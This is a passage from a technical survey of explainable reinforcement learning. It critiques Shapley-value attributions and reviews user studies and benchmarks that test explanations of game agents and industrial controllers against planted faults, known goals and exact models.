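Chen and colleagues describe marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. For a linear model, the marginal value of reading i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is zero whenever the weight βᵢ is zero. This is the same as the reading's occlusion score with the average reading μᵢ as the fill value. A conditional value measures how much a reading helps an observer predict the output, whether or not the model uses that reading. Using health records from 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years without body mass index as an input. Body mass index still received conditional credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They note that this can be useful because it may reveal that a model indirectly depends on something its designers deliberately left out.

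Chen and colleagues also tested whether marginal or conditional Shapley values would better help people whose loan applications a model had rejected. They set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, in the order of their Shapley values, and recorded how fast the predicted risk of default fell. The marginal order worked far better. But their model was linear in the log odds, so setting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its marginal Shapley value, and the marginal order was almost certain to do better. In a simulated search for the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a drug response, the conditional order found more of the right ones. Spreading credit over correlated genes makes sense there because the goal was to learn about the biology rather than the model.

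The marginal version is favoured for explaining why a controller acted, because such an explanation is about the model. But it runs the network on combinations of readings that never occur in the plant. To compute v for x1 alone, it combines a warm reactor with every jacket temperature on record, including the cold ones. This does no harm for controllers A and B, because their rules are simple and we know them. With a neural network, the outputs for such combinations may be as arbitrary as those for a blurred game screen. A viewer can inspect the blurred screen, whereas a SHAP chart shows only the average over all these combinations.

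Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for this reason. They argue that a change in a network's output is uninterpretable if the input doesn't correspond to any valid state. They also think the marginal version's main advantage, giving zero credit to unused inputs, matters little in practice because neural networks use nearly all their inputs to some degree. That may be true, but it doesn't address controller B, which uses both its inputs and still gets the same conditional chart as A.

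Conditional values can be more informative when the sensors diverge. Suppose the reactor reading is 1 and the jacket reading is 0, with a usual correlation of 0.9. Controller B then opens the valve by 5, much further than usual for a reactor this warm, because the jacket has not also warmed up. The marginal values are (5, 0), since the jacket reading equals its average, so a reader could conclude that the jacket sensor did not affect the action. The conditional values are (3.65, 1.35), which attribute part of the action to the unexpectedly low jacket reading. For controller A, the conditional values are (2, 0). They can therefore distinguish the two controllers in situations where the controllers behave differently, provided the records contain enough such situations to estimate the averages.

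### Adding causes, and a robot that moves a lever

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) presents a compromise in which an engineer states which readings influence which others. The missing readings then take the values they would have if somebody forced the known readings to their present values. The paper compares three causal structures for a linear model with two inputs. The results equal the marginal values if a common cause moves both inputs, and the conditional values if each input influences the other.

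If the reactor warms the jacket but the jacket does not warm the reactor, forcing x1 to 1 also brings x2 to 1, while forcing x2 to 1 leaves x1 at its average of 0. For B, the result is then 0 with neither reading forced, 2 with only x1 forced, −3 with only x2 forced, and 2 with both forced. The Shapley values are therefore 3.5 for x1 and −1.5 for x2.

| Causal assumption | Controller A | Controller B |
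|---|---|---|
| A common cause moves both temperatures | 2, 0 | 5, −3 |
| The reactor warms the jacket | 2, 0 | 3.5, −1.5 |
| Each temperature influences the other | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

All three assumptions are defensible for a real reactor. A hotter feed could warm both the reactor and the jacket, the reactor certainly heats the jacket, and a warmer jacket slows the reactor's cooling. The chart therefore depends on a diagram of the plant, which the reader may never see.

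In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared causal Shapley values with those of KernelSHAP, a marginal method in the SHAP package, on a real robot arm that had learned to move a lever to a target angle. The arm's policy reads eight numbers: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distance to the lever, and the lever's present and target angles. They recorded 15 test runs and picked three moments to compare, when the arm was pushing, grasping or pulling the lever.

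KernelSHAP generally assigned more credit to the two distances, while the causal method assigned more to the joint angles. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal result, reasoning that the controller moves the joints and that it is hard to control something without knowing where it is. They conclude that causal information can produce explanations that better match human intuition.

But this agreement partly follows from the causal ordering that Remman and colleagues chose. They placed the joint angles above the distances, and the method transfers credit from effects to their causes. The policy may well read the arm's position mainly from the distances, which contain much of the same information. The experiment can't show whether it does, because nobody changed one set of readings alone and checked how the action changed. For the grasping moment, the causal method gave the lever's angle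 the least credit overall. Remman and colleagues call this curious, since the policy needs information about where the lever is, and they suspect that the method transferred the angle's credit to variables higher in the ordering.

The software also required some false assumptions about the robot. The target angle needed a place in the ordering even though it has no causal connection to the other readings, and the joints had to be declared an influence on the gripper, which isn't necessarily true.

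### Explaining a forecast, an action or a result

A Shapley chart also depends on which output it divides among the inputs. Beechey and colleagues showed in 2023 that Shapley values applied to a value function can mislead when read as an explanation of behaviour. They used a two-by-two grid with the goal beyond the top row. Each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the expected return is 8 from either bottom square and 9 from either top square. The best move from every square is north.

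Suppose the agent is in the bottom left square. If it knows neither coordinate, the average forecast is 8.5, and learning the vertical coordinate y lowers it to 8. If it already knows the horizontal coordinate x, learning y also lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8. The Shapley value of y is therefore −0.5, although y never changes the agent's move or its actual return. This value correctly explains the forecast, but not why the agent goes north.

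The opposite happens in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is 0 in every position and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. Even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block, a chart of Shapley values for the value function would be blank, and the two squares that forced the move would look irrelevant.

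Shapley values that divide an action's probability among the inputs explain the action, but not how well the agent performs. For example, the motor temperature decided between two identical pumps, so it affected the action but not the performance. In one of Beechey and colleagues' grids, the x coordinate did more than the y coordinate to make the best move likely, but the two contributed equally to the return because x also made the worst move more likely.

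To explain performance, they hide some inputs in one state, let the agent act on its average behaviour given the remaining inputs, and measure the return. The agent sees all its inputs in every other state. This correctly gives 0 for both coordinates in the four-square grid. Some values are negative. For example, a simulated taxi that had not yet picked up its passenger did worse when it knew the destination but not the passenger's location, because this led it to drive straight to the destination.

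In 2023, Beechey and colleagues gave a sensible explanation, based on avoiding pick-ups in the wrong place, for why the taxi's y coordinate contributed much more than its x coordinate. In the 2025 paper, they report that they had accidentally swapped the two contributions. They say the explanation was not entirely wrong, but covered only some of the combinations that a Shapley value averages over. Operators will probably also find convincing explanations for incorrect values, since the people who invented the method did.

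### The 2025 framework and its cost

The 2025 framework treats behaviour, outcomes and predictions as three separate games, each with its own version of Shapley's conditions. It extends the method to continuous actions, such as valve positions, by dividing the average action among the features instead of a probability. In its main example, a vehicle meets two road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, both turns lead to equally short routes. The direction and the distance each get 0.25 for behaviour, 0 for outcome and −0.25 for prediction. At the second junction, a wrong turn would make the trip fail, so each gets 2.5 for outcome.

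These numbers separate the three questions well, but the distance on the sign gets as much credit for the turn as the direction, even though the vehicle follows only the direction. The same problem occurred with controller A's unused sensor. In this example, each direction always appears with the same distance, so conditional Shapley values cannot show which one the policy uses.

Saulières describes how researchers summarise a whole policy by computing SHAP values for every state of one or more episodes to show each input's overall effect. In the framework, an input's positive and negative contributions to an action cancel out, so their average over all the states the policy visits is always zero. Summary charts therefore usually show the average size of the contributions without their signs, and an engineer cannot tell from them whether a high temperature opens the valve or closes it.

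Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical because the number of input combinations doubles with each added sensor, reaching about 69 billion for 36 sensors. The framework's largest example is a small version of Minesweeper with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states. The paper has no worked example with continuous actions, because that would require estimating how often the policy visits each region of a continuous space.

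*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses neural networks to estimate Shapley values. One network learns to predict the policy's output when some inputs are hidden, and another learns the Shapley values that fit those predictions. Beechey and Şimşek tested this on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 inputs and 53 states, where they could also compute the exact values. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of up to about 0.1 per value. An error of 0.1 is not negligible next to contributions like the 0.25 for the road signs, although the actual errors may have been much smaller. Errors in the first network also made the second one less accurate.

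The method scales well. A Mastermind game with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states needed about as much training as one with 24 inputs. But nobody can compute the exact values for a game this size, and Beechey and Şimşek note that the training loss only measures how well the second network explains the first network's approximations. They also present a shortcut that skips the first network, which halved the training time in the small game and removed this source of error. The estimates were less accurate when the data came from earlier versions of the policy, which could be a problem in a plant, where records often come from an earlier controller. Continuous states, which most plants have, also remain an unsolved problem for the method.

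Despite these problems, *ReShap* (2026) uses conditional values to turn a trained policy into a more readable surrogate. In normal operation, controllers A and B have the same conditional values, so a surrogate based only on those values could not show which controller it was imitating.

### Rebuilding a flight controller from its SHAP values

Few studies check SHAP values against what a controller does. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) checked them for a controller that keeps learning as it flies a simulated Cessna Citation. They plotted each input's SHAP value against the input and found nearly straight lines, even close to a stall. Straight lines would mean that the controller follows a linear rule. To test this, they fitted a line to each plot, summed the lines to make a new controller,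 and compared its commands with the original controller's for the same recorded states.

The two sets of commands were very close for roll manoeuvres but differed a lot for pitch manoeuvres near a stall, so in those pitch manoeuvres the controller was not following the rule inferred from the SHAP plots. De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suspected that the network's weights had changed during the recording, although they had chosen periods in which the weights varied by less than 10 per cent. The match was much better when they divided one recording into ten shorter periods and analysed each one separately. The controller had been following a roughly linear rule whose slopes kept changing.

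This tests faithfulness, because it compares the explanation with the controller's own commands and the explanation could fail, as it did at first. However, it tests only whether each contribution follows a fixed line. It does not test whether SHAP has divided the credit correctly among correlated inputs, because the contributions add up to the output however SHAP divides them. For example, the conditional values of the reactor controllers lie on perfect straight lines and give the rule u = x1 + x2, which matches every command of both controllers in normal operation. But with the reactor at 1 and the jacket at 0, that rule opens the valve by 1, whereas A opens it by 2 and B by 5. To catch this error, the comparison would need some recorded states in which the correlated readings diverge.

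### A compressed-air system

Bezold and colleagues applied three kinds of explanation to a controller for a factory's compressed-air system, which has two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor. The controller reads the air pressure, demand forecasts at five-second steps, and the current load of each compressor. They trained it in simulation. When they replayed a representative day of factory data, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller.

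They first fixed the pressure at several values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, varied the forecast demand, and plotted the controller's output. They then averaged the sizes of the gradients over 800 random states and computed SHAP values for 120 states, using 1,024 other randomly sampled states to fill in missing readings. Pressure ranked as the most important input with both gradients and SHAP, usually followed by the first forecast. They conclude that the policy is physically plausible and that the compressor loads play a minor role.

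| Check | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Varying demand at fixed pressure | The network's real outputs with normal compressor practice | Engineers' expectations of the policy |
| Gradients and SHAP side by side | Two rankings of the inputs | Agreement between methods |
| SHAP values in low, normal and high pressure | Attributions with the physics of the system | Engineers' expectations of the explanation |
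| Trained and barely trained agents | SHAP rankings for two networks | Faithfulness, but only weakly |

The plots of output against demand are trivially faithful, because they show what the network does at those inputs. They could also have served as a check on the SHAP values, by comparing the predicted effect of a pressure change with the measured one. The agreement between gradients and SHAP is only somewhat reassuring, since both used random states and could miss the same problems. The agreement was also incomplete, because with three compressors and three forecasts, SHAP ranked the load of compressor 1 above the first forecast, whereas the gradients ranked the forecast higher.

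If each reading varied independently, as the description suggests, many of the random states contained demand forecasts that jump up and down within 15 seconds, which real demand seldom does. Marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same when the readings in the background data are independent, but both then describe the controller's behavior in an artificial plant.

The choice of output may also partly explain the finding that compressor loads matter little. Bezold and colleagues computed SHAP values for the sum of the commands to all the compressors. Suppose a high load on one compressor makes the controller turn it down and turn another up by the same amount. The total stays the same, so the load gets a SHAP value of zero, even though it changed how both compressors run. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the loads really have little influence, and they recommend further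 study.

Bezold and colleagues also computed SHAP values for an agent after only five rounds of training, and the load of compressor 1 ranked first, ahead of pressure. Since a different network produced a different ranking, the SHAP values do depend on what the network has learned, as in a randomisation test. They say, however, that SHAP incorrectly identified the compressor load as the most relevant input, and that attributions are meaningful only once an agent has learned plausible control. But the barely trained agent may have based its commands on that load, in which case SHAP correctly described a bad controller. An engineer who dismisses implausible charts as faulty explanations would miss the controllers that most need attention.

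## Testing explanations against planted faults, known goals and exact models

Bezold and colleagues could not show that SHAP was wrong about their barely trained agent, because nobody knew what that agent based its commands on. We do know the rules of reactor controllers A and B, so we can mark any explanation of them as right or wrong. A chart that gives half the credit to A's unused jacket sensor, for example, is wrong. Nobody can read the rule of a large neural network this way, but researchers can arrange to know part of the answer in advance. Some have trained agents with deliberate faults or with different goals. Others have used environments small enough for a computer to work out the consequences of every action.

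In most of these tests, a reader studies the explanation and then answers a question about the agent. The answers are easy to mark, but a wrong answer may come from a bad explanation or from a reader who misunderstood a good one.

### Agents that copy a hint

Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout. The lit pixel showed which action a strong expert agent would most probably take. They then trained "overfit" agents to imitate the expert, which the agents could do by copying the hint. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the blur maps differed clearly in all three games.

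Next, 31 students watched both Breakout agents play, first without saliency maps and then with them, and said which had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% (11 students) | 58.1% (18) |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% (15) | 25.8% (8) |
| Can't tell | 16.1% (5) | 16.1% (5) |

With the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information, whereas 21 had named the ball without the maps. At least three students therefore noticed the hints and still didn't choose the control agent as more robust.

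No group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their minds because they had a second look, but that can hardly explain why so many named the hint pixels. A bigger limitation is that this fault suits the method unusually well, because a hint is a small bright mark away from the action and blurring nearly erases it. Greydanus and colleagues called the example "contrived" in an earlier version of the paper.

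The Pong agent that relied on its opponent's paddle had a similar fault, but nobody had planted it, and the agent's saliency maps gave viewers no reason to suspect a fault.

### An agent that cannot see its own ship

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, planted a fault that was harder to see. They wanted to test counterfactual examples in the form of slightly altered game frames, which they make in three steps:

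1. An encoder network compresses the frame into 16 numbers. Its training penalises it if another network can predict the agent's action from these numbers.
2. A generator network learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the numbers say little about the action, the generator must use the probabilities to draw whatever goes with it.
3. The method alters the agent's internal representation of the frame until the agent prefers a different action, then gives the new probabilities to the generator, which draws the altered frame.

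If z is a compressed version of that representation and a′ is the requested action, the third step looks for

$$\min_{z^*} \lVert z - z^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \pi(z^*, a) = a'.$$

The condition applies to the altered representation z*, so the agent might not choose a′ if it saw the finished image. Olson and colleagues chose not to score the images by the agent's response to them, because an agent may respond strongly to images that no person would mistake for the game. The agent also needs four frames at a time, and the generator draws only one. The method therefore gives no direct evidence that its images are faithful, which makes a test with a known answer especially useful.

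This test used a Space Invaders agent trained with the part of the screen containing its ship masked. The agent needed 160 million training steps, compared with 50 million for the normal agent, but reached nearly the same average score.

Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched both agents, and said which one was malfunctioning and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. Then they studied 20 explanations, ticked the objects each agent seemed to pay attention to, saw a chart of their own ticks, and answered the original questions again. Half of them saw the generated images, and the other half saw real frames, which the researchers picked from 25 million recorded ones as the nearest in which the agent had acted differently.

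| Answer | Before generated images | After generated images | Before real frames | After real frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent (correct) | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Correct agent and correct blind spot | 0 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 5 (17%) |

This is better evidence than the Breakout survey because both groups answered twice. The group with real frames didn't improve at picking out the flawed agent, so practice alone can't explain the other group's rise from 57 to 90 per cent.

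The generated images worked because they never moved the flawed agent's ship. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which presents another image generator, shows that neither generator moved the ship that the flawed agent couldn't see, even when the requested action was the opposite of the original one, though both sometimes changed it for the normal agent. The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in one example the ship had moved too, which hid the flaw. The generated images were more useful here even though a separate group of 30 people had rated them less realistic than the real frames, at 4.00 compared with 4.97 on a six-point scale.

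Olson and colleagues conclude that no explanation is better than a bad one. Their data support this only weakly. The fall from 19 correct answers to 14 is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), and the number of people who chose the wrong agent stayed at nine. The real frames mostly made people less sure. (The paper also states that the real frames significantly improved identification, which its own table contradicts.)

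### Summaries of three Frogger players

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used planted defects to test behaviour summaries. In Frogger, a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping between logs, to reach a lilypad. They trained one well-tuned agent and two with defects. One saw cars from too far away, and the other received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river instead of the usual 200. The table shows how many lives each agent lost over 2,000 test games.

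| Agent | Average level reached | Lost in the river | Hit by a car | Ran out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Far-sighted | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Heavy river penalty | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The study recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven kinds of summary, most of which had four clips of about five seconds each. One kind showed only moments when the agent expected a high return, another showed only moments when it expected a low one, and others showed common or rare situations. Participants said where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, and whether it could reach advanced levels.

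Summaries with only good moments or only bad ones gave people wrong expectations of the agent's performance. Summaries of frequent and infrequent situations gave a better idea of its general ability. All the clips showed the agent's real behavior, so a summary can mislead through selection alone. An operator who sees only a controller's best recoveries can likewise form wrong expectations of its performance.

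The study also shows how hard it is to write an answer key, even for a fault the researchers planted themselves. The key for "needs practice" was the number of deaths in each region of the game, excluding lives lost by running out of moves. But running out of moves accounted for 70 per cent of the far-sighted agent's losses and was the main effect of its defect. The agent with the heavy penalty never died in the river because it never jumped onto the logs. According to the key, it needed no practice there, although the river was the only reason it never reached a lilypad.

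### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Researchers choose planted faults partly for convenience. Olson and colleagues settled on hiding the ship from their agent after trying several other faults. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see bullets spent most of its time hiding under the barriers, so people could spot both faults without any explanation. Hiding the barriers had no effect because the agent learned where they were, and an agent that couldn't see the enemies never learned to play well. Hiding the ship was a reasonable choice, but a missing object is the kind of fault that a method that redraws objects is likely to reveal. A controller that reacts too late, or one whose reward undervalues safety, might leave no such sign in an image.

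The participants also had help that an engineer usually lacks. They knew that one of two agents was faulty, could compare it with a sound one, and chose the blind spot from a list of four. Random guessing would identify both the faulty agent and its blind spot 12.5 per cent of the time.

False alarms matter much more in that situation. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 controllers are faulty, and an engineer using explanations flags 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. The engineer would flag 18 faulty controllers and 98 sound ones, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Asking people to choose between two agents can't show how often they would wrongly flag a single sound one.

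### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure whether an explanation helps somebody repair the agent. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes and runs code receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent. The benchmark then scores the repaired agent by

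$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{sound}} - P_{\text{broken}}},$$

where P is the agent's performance on its task. The main score treats anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Suppose the sound agent earns 100 points and the broken one 40. If the language model gets it back to 85 with an explanation method and to 79 without one, the scores are 0.75 and 0.65, and the method gets credit for the difference of 0.10. Another control tells the language model in plain words what the fault is, which separates the difficulty of finding a fault from that of fixing it.

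One of the planned environments is a simplified data centre where a learned controller runs the cooling. The planted faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5 °C too high, and a controller that trained on summer weather but runs in winter.

The sensor fault shows how an explanation can be faithful but of limited use. The controller would cool more than necessary, and a faithful chart would attribute this to the high temperature reading, which at least identifies the right instrument to check. But the chart would probably highlight the same sensor on a day when it worked perfectly, because a cooling controller should respond to temperature. The engineer needs to know that the reading is wrong, and no explanation of the policy can show this unless someone compares the reading with another instrument.

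Rachum and colleagues predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. They expect this when a method confidently reports a real symptom instead of the cause. They plan to report scores both with and without the lower limit of 0, because the limit would hide any harm.

So far this is a design with hypotheses, and the first pilot is left for a later paper. The pilot can't remove some of the design's limits. The language model never has to name the cause of a fault, so it could score well by retraining the cooling controller on the faulty readings while the sensor stays broken. It may also do better with text than with heatmaps, whereas a person might prefer the heatmap. The planted faults leave out problems that are common in real systems, such as data pipeline errors and mismatched software versions.

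### Guessing what an agent was trained to do

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, avoided faults altogether. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards:

- "Eat dots" gave a point for every dot.
- "Eat energy pills and ghosts" gave a point for each of these.
- "Survive" gave half a point for every step without losing a life.
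- "Lose a life" took away half a point for every step alive.

One hundred people answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, giving 400 answers per kind. In each question, they saw a game screen with an explanation of one agent's behaviour there and chose which of the four goals the agent had. The researchers produced explanations of all four agents for every screen, so people could not infer the goal from the screen alone, and guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

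A video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training produced the highest share of correct answers, 53.0 per cent. The share was 34.9 per cent with a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, 28.7 per cent with a sentence naming the next action, and 22.5 per cent with SARFA maps, which mark the features that favour the chosen action over the others. With 400 answers, the score for SARFA maps is too close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing to show that the maps were worse than guessing.

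One goal inflated the expected-reward summary's average score. The summary reached 50.5 per cent for "lose a life", but this was the only goal with negative rewards, so a reader could identify it from the minus sign. The average for the other goals was about 30 per cent. The sentences about the next action did best for "survive", at 46.5 per cent, but people chose "survive" in 36 per cent of all their answers to these questions, so part of that success came from a preference for this answer.

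The participants also rated their confidence in each answer. The table groups the two highest and the two lowest of five levels.

| Explanation | Share of answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Correct when neutral | Correct when unconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video from training | 68% | 57% | 49% | 38% |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 33% | 35% |
| Next action in words | 55% | 28% | 29% | 33% |
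| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 25% | 18% |

People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy only with the video. With SARFA maps, they were confident in nearly half their answers, but only about a quarter of those answers were right. Towers and colleagues report that, with the sentence about the next action, accuracy fell as confidence rose. However, the differences are small, and the highest accuracy, for "very unconfident" answers, is based on only nine answers. A safer reading is that confidence was not a useful guide to accuracy with that sentence.

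General ratings of the explanations reflected accuracy no better. People rated their understanding of the next-action sentence at 3.50 out of 5, almost the same as the video's 3.56, despite a gap of 24 percentage points in accuracy. They gave the expected-reward summary the lowest ratings, although it had the second-highest accuracy. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about asking people to judge explanations, even when the question is only whether an explanation helped.

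### Is the reader or the explanation at fault?

For every goal, the most common answer with SARFA maps was wrong. Towers and colleagues interpret this as people consistently misreading the maps, because what people think matters for a goal differs from what matters to the network. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because if people had guessed evenly among the four goals, a wrong answer would have been the most common for all four about a third of the time. The best evidence of misreading is that people mistook the "lose a life" agent for one that eats dots in 37 of 100 answers, while the next most common answer was given 25 times.

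A SARFA map could also be perfectly faithful and still fail this test, because it explains the agent's next action, and agents with different goals may respond to the same objects. A nearby ghost should affect both an agent that avoids ghosts and one that tries to lose a life, and the map marks the ghost without showing whether the agent is heading towards it. These results are a good reason not to use SARFA maps to infer an agent's goal, but they provide little evidence of whether the maps are correct.

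The video has the opposite advantage, because it shows the agent pursuing its goal. A fair comparison would include an ordinary clip of the agent continuing to play from the same screen. If that clip worked equally well, people would have learned from the agent's behaviour, and the explanation method would have added nothing.

Some errors were certainly the participants' own. Several wrote that the task or the explanations had confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Participants took a median of 14 minutes to complete the whole survey, including 16 goal questions. The agents also had fairly short training and sometimes made moves that did not serve their goals.

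Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by training a simple classifier to identify the goal from the explanations alone. If it succeeded with maps it had not seen before, the explanations would contain the information and people would be missing it. If it failed too, better instructions for readers probably wouldn't help. To find out whether people notice that an explanation is wrong, researchers have to vary its correctness deliberately, which none of these studies did.

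### Exact answers about a dam

Written reasons are harder to grade than a choice among four goals. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses probabilistic model checking to compute exact answers to grade them against. A model checker takes a complete description of an environment (every state, every action and the probability of every outcome) and calculates the probability of reaching a goal or a dangerous state. For each state s, it gives the highest achievable probability of success, V(s); the probability of success after each possible action a, Q(s, a); and the lowest achievable probability of danger, D(s).

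The researchers used seven small environments, including a dam whose operator must keep the reservoir within safe limits and meet demand while the inflow varies at random. They gave three language models a description of an environment and a state, then asked ten types of questions, such as which action is best, which is worst, and which of two states is safer. They mostly picked hard cases, such as two states that were almost equally dangerous.

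Qwen3.5 averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70, and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. Qwen3.5's lead over Gemma 4 31B is convincing, but the claim that Gemma 3 1B is worse than random isn't. In four of the environments, every score for two of the question types is exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that each score is based on a single case. Without these eight scores per model, Gemma 3 1B would average about 0.50 and random answers about 0.47.

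On the dam task, Qwen3.5 named the best action in 95 per cent of cases. But it picked the safer of two states only 45 per cent of the time, and did no better than chance at detecting whether a set of states contained one from which success was impossible. These cases were chosen to be difficult, but on randomly chosen ones it still scored only 55 and 50 per cent respectively. A system that recommends the right gate setting may therefore fail to identify the more dangerous situation, even though an operator might reasonably assume it can.

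However, this test compared the language models' answers with optimal behaviour rather than having them explain a trained policy, which may behave quite differently. Someone can correctly state that controller A ignores the jacket sensor without knowing the best valve position, so Gross and Spieker go too far in arguing that a language model must pass such tests before it can explain any policy in the environment faithfully. Passing could even be a hazard, since a language model that can identify the best reason for an action can give that reason for a controller that took the action for a bad reason.

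The same technique could test explanations of a real policy. Gross and Spieker point out that once the policy fixes the action in every state, the model checker can calculate the exact probability of flooding under that policy. It could then check the claim about the flood in a statement such as "the controller opened the gate because keeping it closed would probably have caused a flood". A separate test would still be needed to establish whether the controller opened the gate for that reason. Checking every state is feasible only for fairly small models, so most plants would need heavy simplification first.

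### Running the policy to check what an explanation implies

If no exact model of the environment exists, researchers can still query the policy itself. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* does this in CRAFTER-XAI-Bench to test and improve explanations. The benchmark has 41 scenarios with three policies for the game Crafter. One policy's reward favours diamonds, another's favours a large inventory, and the third's penalises attacks on monsters.

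For each explanation, a language model writes five predictions of the form "if the state changed in this way, the policy would take that action". The benchmark makes each change, runs the policy, and counts the correct predictions. The language model may write predictions that test the explanation poorly, but it doesn't judge whether they are correct.

The paper's method, FAX, checks an explanation before anyone reads it. It splits a draft into claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the state and running the policy. For example, to test the claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, FAX can remove the iron from the state and check whether the action changes. It then drops or rewrites claims that fail.

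| Explanation | Correct predictions | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of several explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| As above, after rereading its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

When its explanations were not checked, the language model turned the tools' output into nearly perfect prose, but fewer than one in five of the resulting predictions were correct. Asking it to reconsider its draft hardly helped. Starting from identical drafts, FAX scored 0.22 higher than this reconsideration step and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. These results show a wide gap between the plausibility and the faithfulness of explanations of a learned policy, although the same language model wrote the explanations and judged their fluency, and the study had no human participants.

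Part of FAX's lead may come from the similarity between its method and the test. FAX changes the state and reports what the policy did, and the benchmark then changes the same state and scores predictions of what the policy will do. An explanation that includes FAX's own test results therefore makes some of the predictions easy. In its experiments on medical, criminal and credit data, the paper gives less weight to predictions that copy a change stated in the explanation, but it describes no such correction for Crafter. It also acknowledges that a fair control would give an unchecked explainer the same number of extra queries to the policy. Even with this possible advantage, more than half of the predictions from FAX's explanations were wrong.

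The experiments on ordinary data also show that background knowledge can make explanations seem faithful. A language model with no access to the classifier it was explaining scored 0.74, where guessing would score 0.5. Every method that could query the classifier scored lower, including FAX at 0.70. The language model had presumably learned that high glucose goes with diabetes, and the classifier had learned the same thing. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important input and retrained it, FAX stayed at about 0.70, but the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text. An explainer for a chemical plant would have plenty of textbook chemistry to draw on, so a useful test needs some controllers that do not follow the textbook.

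The paper calls tools that run the policy "inherently faithful", which is true only in a narrow sense. Its editing tool changes the list of 104 features that the policy takes as input but not the game itself, so the edit is a perturbation rather than a state intervention. The policy's response to the edited list is real, but the list may describe a situation that Crafter could never produce.

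## What wrong explanations do to people's predictions, reliance and confidence

A wrong explanation does little harm if nobody acts on it, or if the people who read it notice the mistake. To find out what usually happens, researchers give people a system that produces answers, add explanations of varying quality, and record what the people do. Most of these systems classify pictures or records, and people can accept or reject each answer. The experiments measure four main outcomes:

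- Prediction is how often a person correctly predicts the system's answer from the explanation. Researchers call this forward simulation.
- Overreliance is how often a person follows the system when it is wrong.
- Underreliance is how often a person rejects the system's answer when it is right.
- Confidence is how sure people are of their decisions, or how far they say they trust or understand the system.

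A chart can cause underreliance by making an operator distrust a good controller, or overreliance by making a bad controller look sensible. The operator could be equally confident in both cases.

Researchers also count overreliance in different ways. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) counts every wrong answer that a person accepts. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) counts only cases in which a person switches from the right answer to the system's wrong one. Suppose a system gets ten yes-or-no questions wrong, and a person working alone gets six of them right. After seeing the system's answers, the person switches on two of those six. The person now agrees with the system on six of the ten questions, the four they originally got wrong and the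 two they switched on. Overreliance is therefore 60 per cent by the first count, but two out of six, or 33 per cent, by the second. The second count isolates the system's influence better, but it works only if people decide before they see the system's answer.

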